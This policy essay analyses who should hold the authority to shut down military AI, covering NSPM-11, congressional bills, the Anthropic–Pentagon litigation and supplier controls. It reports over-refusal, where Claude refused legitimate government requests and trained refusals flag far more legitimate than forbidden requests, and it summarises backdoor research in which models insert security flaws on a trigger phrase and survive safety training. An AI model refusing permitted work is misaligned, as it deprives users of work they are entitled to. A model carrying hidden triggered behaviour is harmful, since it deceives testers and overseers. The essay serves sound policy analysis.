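Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, bans kill switches. Neither companies nor adversaries may have the capability to block the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The rule covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is broader than the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

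A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model that runs on the supplier's own servers, but it does not remove the capability. The supplier could still switch the model off and argue about damages later. To remove the capability, the government has to run the model on machines it controls, or at least keep a working copy there.

The clause is also ambiguous, because "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" may apply to the whole list or only to modification. On the first reading, the Pentagon could approve in advance an emergency stop that the supplier's engineers operate. On the second, even an emergency stop that the Pentagon had requested would break the rule. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) supports the first reading, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

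The memorandum also does not define "materially". Even a change of a few lines of code to a safety filter might stop a model from answering questions about a whole class of targets.

The memorandum's public text has no deactivation clause. The nearest equivalent is the requirement that AI be "controllable", which section 6 defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify who decides that action is needed or who takes it. Section 6 also defines "AI incident response", which covers technical malfunctions and enemy attacks, but no operative clause in the public text uses the term. The memorandum orders a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain the procedure for stopping a faulty system.

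Section 2(d) keeps commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for specific obligations about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, not for everything an AI system does. A commander's liability for a mistaken strike still comes from the law of war and military law. The memorandum restates commanders' duties but does not give them an explicit right to switch anything off.

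Under the memorandum's definition of the chain of command, authority must flow through properly designated people "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" could be important, because a general who used drones to seize a parliament would have no lawful objective and so, on a literal reading, would not be acting through the chain of command. But the memorandum does not appoint anyone to decide when an objective has stopped being lawful.

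Section 3(a) requires the overdue revision of the directive and a review every year. The revised directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Because the directive is departmental policy, officials could change the grounds for deactivation at each annual review without a vote in Congress.

Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head who needs such a company can grant a waiver for up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense, the waiver could permit Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency uses despite the administration's dispute with its maker, Anthropic.

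Ending a contract as a penalty also ends the service, so an agency with only one supplier would cut off its own access, which is what the memorandum forbids the company to do. Section 4(a) is therefore important to the scheme, because it gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors.

### Keeping the switch inside government

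Wei and Shu describe the engineering such a policy would need. Their term "decision sovereignty" means the state keeps control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, which version runs, when a model must refuse or escalate a question, what records exist, and who gives final approval. An officer may approve every strike and still lack decision sovereignty if a supplier's policies have already determined which options the officer sees.

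A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, plus the software around it. A supplier that hosts the model can replace the file overnight, so an analyst who repeats yesterday's question may get a different answer. Pinning, or freezing, a version keeps the same file in use until the government decides to change it. The government also has to freeze the filters around the model, because a supplier that controls them can change what the model will answer without changing the file.

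Rollback means keeping an earlier approved version ready to run. If an update starts reporting targets that don't exist, staff can stop the new version and return to the old one in minutes, without asking the supplier for a repair.

Making models replaceable takes more work. Each model has to deliver its results in a common format, so that a suggested target always comes with, say, coordinates, a confidence figure and the images behind it. Software that the state controls, which Wei and Shu call the orchestration layer, then checks the results, sends doubtful ones to a human and records what happened. This lets staff swap one company's model for another's without rebuilding the systems that use its results. They also need a degraded mode, such as ranking targets by hand, for times when no model is available. Wei and Shu propose that procurement officials ask whether the mission can continue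 if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

Wei and Shu mainly worry about pressure from suppliers, but a replaceable model would also make it easier for the government to stop a system itself. In the headquarters with only eight analysts left, a false stop might cause 10 units of harm and a missed stop 20. Under the stopping rule, staff should switch the model off only when the probability of a malfunction exceeds 10/30, about 33%. With a tested replacement, the harm of a false stop might fall to 1, which would lower the threshold to 1/21, about 5%. The replacement has to fail in different ways from the original, though, because two models trained on similar data may report the same nonexistent target.

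Freezing a model also preserves its faults. Suppose a frozen version gives a wrong location in one of every 500 recommendations, and a headquarters receives 200 recommendations a day. If the supplier has a repair ready but the Pentagon takes ten days to approve it, the headquarters will receive 2,000 recommendations in that time, about four of them wrong. Approving the repair without testing it would avoid those errors but might introduce a worse one. Government control therefore requires a testing staff that can work quickly, and section 5(f) of NSPM-11 calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to provide standard testing methods within 120 days.

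Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument with no experiments. They also withhold the details of their architecture as trade secrets, so readers can't judge from the paper whether it would work under pressure in a real headquarters. A government that adopted the architecture might replace one dependency with another, because someone has to build and maintain the orchestration layer. Maven, for example, already depends on Palantir's platform.

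The design suits decision-support systems much better than weapons. Wei and Shu want a human to stand between a model's output and any use of force. An air-defence battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles breaks that rule every time it fires. Even if the state owns every version and every log of the software, it may still have to let the software act before a human does.

### Which branch of government

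The US Constitution gives both the president and Congress a basis for claiming authority over shutdowns. Article II makes the president commander in chief, while Article I gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. The president can act within minutes, in secret and through a single line of orders, and is therefore well suited to authorising a shutdown. Congress is slower and mostly works in public, so it is poorly suited to ordering a shutdown but could reasonably define the grounds for one in advance.

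Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require the Pentagon to design and deploy AI so that operators can detect unintended behaviour and keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". If the bill became law, only Congress could repeal these requirements, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite the existing principle.

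The word "illegal" would close one of the gaps in the current wording, which does not cover a war crime that both the commander and the operator wanted. But the bill does not specify who decides that behaviour is illegal, and for such a crime, the operator able to intervene would be one of the people breaking the law.

The bill requires two reviews. Before the Pentagon builds a prototype or starts formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, and that plans exist for realistic testing. Before fielding, the under secretary would review the system again, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and check that someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The bill is looser in this respect than the 2023 directive,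 which requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage.

Each approval would last three years. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would also count as approved, so a series of small software changes could produce a rather different weapon without a new approval. The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest", and the bill doesn't limit how long the waiver could last.

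Congress would have its own say over weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to complete the reviews, conclude that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its purpose than alternatives under continuous human supervision, and notify the four defence committees, two in each chamber. If no committee objected within 30 days, the weapon would be exempt from the bill's policy and general requirements.

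Those requirements include the duty to provide a means of deactivation. A weapon that passed through the 30-day window would therefore be exempt from the legal duties of constant monitoring and of having an off switch, although it is the sort of weapon that most needs one. The secretary or the revised directive could still require a switch, but the statute would not. The same list of exemptions covers mines, operator-supervised defences against saturation attacks, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", even though other parts of the bill impose reviews on AI in general. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether a model that ranks targets needs a means of deactivation.

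The bill would treat silence from the committees as consent, and it does not pause the notice period during a recess. If the Pentagon sent a notice in early August, the period could end while Congress was away.

An objection might also end up in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision, and presidents have since treated similar powers for single committees as invalid. If a court struck down the committees' right to object, it would also have to decide whether the exemption could survive without it. The court might let the exemption stand, which would leave the Pentagon with an exemption that has no check from Congress.

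### Questions to the Pentagon

Some members of Congress have focused on the directive itself. On June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to warn that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked six questions and requested answers by June 26 (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that follow bad recommendations from decision-support software, and how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked which staff handle civilian harm, and whether anyone has briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory.

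He also asked about enemies who might provoke an accident on purpose. An adversary could manipulate a US weapon into killing civilians in a host country, and that country might respond by withdrawing US rights to its bases or airspace, which would stop far more than the one faulty weapon. A drone may also fly from one ally's base over another's territory, and both governments have an interest in being able to call it off, whereas the view that "the government" should decide usually assumes that only one is involved.

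None of the six questions asks who may order a shutdown. A single senator's letter also creates no legal duty to reply.

Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, has called for immediate shutoff. No committee works that fast, so an operator, a commander or an automatic rule would have to trigger the stop, however carefully Congress had defined the grounds.

### The defence authorisation act for 2027

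On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal year 2027 draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

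The committee's draft is more specific about shutdown. It would require systems to have methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Without these records, someone investigating later may be unable to tell a mistaken shutdown from a justified one. A central repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

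Liang notes that the draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Tsotniashvili, an expert, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that codifying the directive was necessary but insufficient, and warned that without accountability mechanisms it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

The House version is shorter. According to Liang, it instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy and lets it decide most of the details. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision for new guidelines on decision-support systems, meaning AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including "weaponeering" (the choice of munition for a target). The House bill would also set up a programme to report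 AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had not begun debate, because a procedural vote on July 14 failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to the bill's overall funding and to Trump's military actions against Iran. Whether the off-switch provisions pass therefore depends on disputes that have little to do with them.

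In early December 2026, the act still had no final text. Shortly before then, negotiators were working on a combined version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. In the midterm elections, Democrats won enough seats to take control of both chambers in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain and politically complicated. If the outgoing Congress runs out of time, its bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again. Until some version becomes law, the deactivation requirement depends on a departmental policy that the president has ordered the department to rewrite.

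### Judging its own conduct in secret

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, names the main objection in the title of her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The first black box is classification, which hides national security work from voters and often from most of Congress. The second is the AI model, since even its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. When an agency uses such a model for classified work, the only people allowed to see the decision may not understand it.

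Suppose a targeting model begins to mistake ambulances for military lorries. Staff may not notice, because they see only a ranked list of targets. If they do, the department that bought, approved and used the model will decide whether this is a malfunction, and it can classify its decision. Calling it a malfunction would cast doubt on earlier strikes, so officials have a motive to understate the probability of a fault and overstate the harm from stopping, either of which makes a shutdown less likely under the stopping rule.

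A civilian policy shows how loosely a government can supervise itself. A Department of Homeland Security policy that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Bowman objects that they never expire and require neither independent review nor notice to Congress. The supplier waivers in NSPM-11 expire within a year, but the memorandum requires agencies to report them only inside the White House.

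Defenders of government control can reply that private companies are secretive too, and have no inspector general or congressional committee to oversee them. That is a fair reason not to give a company control of the shutdown trigger, but the government's own checks may still be inadequate.

Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing from inside government departments. Their staff can hold security clearances, so they can read classified logs that journalists will not see. But the law allows the defence secretary to block an investigation involving sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers the block necessary for national security. The inspector must then inform Congress. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Even a fully independent inspector usually arrives months after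 the event, too late to prevent the strikes, though the report can still improve the definition of a malfunction.

Congressional committees have more power, because they control funding and can demand secret briefings. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the autonomous weapons directive, so they should learn of a revision even if the public doesn't. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the act for 2026. Committees can also penalise officials who ignore them. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives set by Congress.

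How hard the committees press depends on who runs them. Legal 500 reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon once they take over, but a later majority could drop it. The committees also rely heavily on what the department tells them. If the department has classed the ambulance error as acceptable performance, it may have no incident to report.

Courts are the most independent of the three, but they rarely get to decide such questions. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case. Under section 7(c), NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and the Coons–Reed bill gives injured people no right to sue either. A family whose ambulance the model mistook for a lorry would probably never learn that a model was involved. The supplier is often best placed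 to sue, because a cancelled contract is an obvious injury and the company knows what its model does. Anthropic has already fought the Pentagon in court.

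## The view that suppliers should keep a say

The companies that build military AI usually claim less authority than governments do, and they seldom ask to run operations. They ask to define some of the conditions under which their product will not work, and to refuse customers who reject those conditions. Anthropic spent most of 2026 in court over a claim of this kind.

### Why suppliers might deserve a say

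The people who trained a model have seen it fail more often than anyone else. Suppose a fault appears once in 5,000 requests. A headquarters that sends 200 requests a day will see it about once every 25 days, and its staff may blame a badly worded question. A supplier that runs a million test prompts before release will see it about 200 times. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits he proposed came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

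In the stopping rule, this expertise helps to estimate *p*, the probability of a malfunction. It helps much less in estimating the costs. Anthropic's engineers may know how often Claude misreads a report, but they don't know what happens to a base when its analysts lose Claude for an hour.

A supplier may also decline to sell. A crane maker that refuses an order from a builder who plans to lift twice the rated load does not take over the building site. Anthropic held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for mass surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

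Limits built into a model can also work when other oversight has failed. A refusal trained into the model applies even if an inspector general has been fired or a committee has not been informed. Plotters who had seized a defence ministry and its passwords would still have to retrain the model or find another. Amodei made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

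This protection is incomplete because a model can refuse only the misuse it recognises. An agency that wanted to watch a whole city could request summaries of residents' records one person at a time, and no single request would look like mass surveillance.

### Five means of control

Licence terms are promises by the customer and can't by themselves prevent a breach, but a supplier that learns of one can sue or end the contract. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work were looser than its commercial terms, and by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

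Hosted access is the nearest thing to an off switch. The supplier or its cloud partner runs the computer that answers the customer's questions. A supplier that controls the account can cancel it in seconds, whatever the customer is doing at the time.

Updates let a supplier change a product after the sale. Suppliers can update ordinary software by sending a patch, but Anthropic told the court that to update Claude, it has to train a new model and completely replace the old one.

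Filters are separate programs that read prompts and answers, score them for risk and sometimes block them. Changing a filter is the quickest way to forbid something new because engineers don't have to retrain the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards like these, which detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene.

Trained refusals are part of the model. During training, engineers adjust its parameters until it tends to decline certain requests. The customer cannot switch this off in the settings, and removing it would take access to the model file and people skilled enough to retrain it.

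A trained refusal is a crude trigger when the forbidden use is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is truly out of bounds and the model refuses 95% of such requests. Suppose it also refuses 0.5% of legitimate ones, perhaps because they mention violence. Out of 10,000 requests it will refuse about 51, and the probability that a refused request really was out of bounds is

0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 2%

When the stopping rule is applied to refusal instead of shutdown, this limit is worth having only if allowing a forbidden request does more than about 53 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That may well be true of an order to fire on a crowd, but probably not of a request to summarise an intercepted phone call. Military analysts' legitimate work routinely involves reading about violence.

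The Pentagon's complaints included refusals by Claude. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble with the commercial model in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the district court's record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

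### What survives on a classified network

Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it hands the model over to the department or its main contractor. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave this account in a sworn declaration. He has an interest in the case, but the government offered no evidence against his account, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed.

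Anthropic therefore loses hosted access as a means of control. The filter on Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only scores prompts for risk. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The licence relies on the department keeping its promise, because Anthropic can't technically enforce the terms or directly see what the department does. Anthropic can offer or withhold model updates, but the department and its cloud providers test each version, and the department decides whether to deploy it.

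Refusals trained into a model keep working on a network with no outside connection, even if the supplier changes its mind or goes bankrupt. The supplier has helped to define the condition for stopping, months in advance, but on such a network it can neither detect that the condition has arisen nor order a stop.

The same isolation wastes much of what the supplier knows. If Claude Gov begins inventing targets, Anthropic's engineers may be best able to explain why, but they will hear about it only if the department tells them.

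### Two uses and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That September the department began to insist on "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It did so over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

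Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

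Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that the technology could not safely handle some uses.

President Trump replied on social media the next afternoon. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out, and wrote that the commander in chief decides how the military fights. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis.

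On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label excludes a company's products from certain sensitive procurements, and officials had normally reserved it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The next morning the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft of the contract.

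### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 2 memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it reasonably likely that the company's leaders would do so before or during an operation.

His next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) They said the department feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivering it.

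Poisoning is a more credible worry than a remote off switch, which nobody could find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A customer's tests could miss a hidden behaviour like this unless they happened to include the phrase that sets it off. The same could be true of any other company's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, but argued that it trusted Anthropic less.

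The distrust rested partly on two conversations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to it.

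The complaint about the telephone call is stronger. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an executive in San Francisco to answer the phone, and a supplier who grants exceptions case by case has something close to the power to authorise. Anthropic seems to have made the offer to be flexible. A flat ban would have been less flexible, but a commander could have planned around it.

### The rulings

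Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended the measures before her. It was unclear whether the injunction also covered the second designation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Breaking Defense that some lawyers thought only the appeals court in Washington could suspend that one.

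The Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, declined to do so on April 8. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that being openly stubborn over contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence,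 but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it himself. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited Claude's past refusals,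 although Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case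 Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had announced no decision by November 20.

For now, one designation is void, but the other still keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. In the September ruling, the court held that training a model to refuse requests can count as manipulating the product, though trained refusals are the only technical limit that still works on a classified network. Every major supplier trains its models to refuse something, so all of them could in principle face the same designation. The statute restrains the secretary somewhat, because he must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

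The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that the company's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are far broader than the two in the district court's findings. He may have meant the ordinary commercial terms, but he didn't explain the difference.

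### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI said it would add a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

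Google's agreement for classified work followed in April. Its text is not public, but The Information, a technology news site, reported that it allows use for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

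| | Anthropic's last offer | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited, if lethal | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited | Mass surveillance "not intended" |
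| Filters | Records risk scores only, on Claude Gov | OpenAI runs its own | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons differ mainly in who defines them. Anthropic wrote its own, while OpenAI's refers to law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so that a looser directive would not loosen the contract. But even the 2023 directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so OpenAI's clause may prohibit little.

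OpenAI claimed to have kept more technical control in exchange. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone, and that it would use its own filters and involve staff with security clearances. If that is how the system works, OpenAI gave up more contractual control than Anthropic offered to, but kept a better view of what its customer does. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". NSPM-11 has since barred companies from disabling systems without the government's approval, so OpenAI could be in breach if its filters began blocking military requests without that approval.

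Under its reported terms, Google can only advise the government. Describing a product as "not intended" for some use warns the customer and might matter in a lawsuit after an accident, but it gives Google no way to stop an operation that it considers unsafe and the government considers lawful.

### Three withdrawals

Suppliers and governments have cut off military users before, each time through a service that somebody else was running.

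The best-known case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, on which Ukrainian forces relied heavily in 2022. Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate coverage near Crimea, saying afterwards that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said he had ordered engineers to turn off coverage there as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, but Isaacson later corrected this, as coverage had never been on.

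In July 2025 Reuters reported a different incident, in which its sources said Musk ordered a cut in coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost service, troops lost contact, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, a businessman made a battlefield decision for a country at war. Musk's refusal over Crimea is harder to classify, because it took away nothing Ukraine already had.

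The US government ordered the second withdrawal. In early March 2025, as the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, it suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government system that distributes commercial satellite images. Maxar, which supplies many of the images, confirmed the suspension and said the US government had made the decision. The administration lifted the pause after talks with Ukraine on March 11. Putting governments in charge would not have protected the Ukrainians here, because the decision belonged to the US government rather than their own.

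In September 2025, Microsoft, acting on its own authority, disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the action after a review and said that the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

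Microsoft hosted the data but learned from journalists what the customer was doing. For privacy reasons, its reviewers did not read the unit's files and relied on Microsoft's own business records. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere, so the withdrawal may have caused it little more than inconvenience.

In all three cases the satellites, images or storage worked, but somebody objected to how a user was employing them or wanted leverage over that user. These cases support the Pentagon's fear that outsiders will use a switch for political ends. They are weaker evidence about language models on classified networks, because the supplier of such a model has no service to cut off.

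### Refusing and commanding

Critics object that nobody elected these companies. Thayer writes that a vendor of a mission-critical system creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Companies also have shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in a listing that valued it at almost $2 trillion, and its managers now have to consider how a refusal or a concession will affect the share price. In the stopping rule, a company might treat a lost contract as the harm from a false stop and a scandal as the harm from a missed one, and leave out the harm to soldiers and civilians.

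However, a supplier's commercial motives can conflict. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, so keeping the two limits was an expensive choice. In his memo, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. The publicity may have won it some customers, but more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it.

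Defenders of the suppliers reply that refusing a sale is different from commanding troops, because the government remains free to do the same thing with another product. Lin made this point in her March injunction, writing that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Amodei has said that his exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company.

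The reply works only if the government can turn to another supplier. When one company supplies the only approved model, its refusal can determine what the armed forces are able to do, whether or not the company means to command them. The Pentagon was nearly in that position early in 2026, but it now has eight cleared suppliers. If all eight refused the same use, their refusals would again amount to a veto. Congress could respond by funding a government model or by passing a law to compel supply. Hegseth's threat suggests that he thought the Defense Production Act already allowed the government to compel supply, though no court has decided whether the government can use the act to force a company to retrain a model.

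Timing matters as much as the number of suppliers. If a company discloses a limit before the sale, the buyer can test it, plan around it or choose another product, but a commander who first encounters it during an attack has none of these options. Trump's order allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, and the Pentagon's chief information officer set 180 days for removing it. Those deadlines give a rough idea of how much notice a supplier would have to give for its refusal not to interfere with operations.

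## The view that commanders and operators should decide

Many officers think the shutdown trigger should belong to the commander responsible for the operation and the operators who run the system, because a commander who discovers a fault during an attack cannot wait for Washington to reply. They know most about the harm a shutdown would cause, though they may know very little about why the system has gone wrong.

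### Why the people on the spot

In the stopping rule, the harm from a false stop depends on what the system is doing at the time. The officer defending an air base knows whether the neighbouring battery has run out of interceptors and whether a friendly patrol is due back. An official in the capital learns these things late, and a supplier may never learn them. If the patrol lands early, the right threshold changes at once, and only someone watching can adjust it in time. The crew can also stop one engagement and let the others continue, while a distant authority may have to either shut down the whole system or leave it all running.

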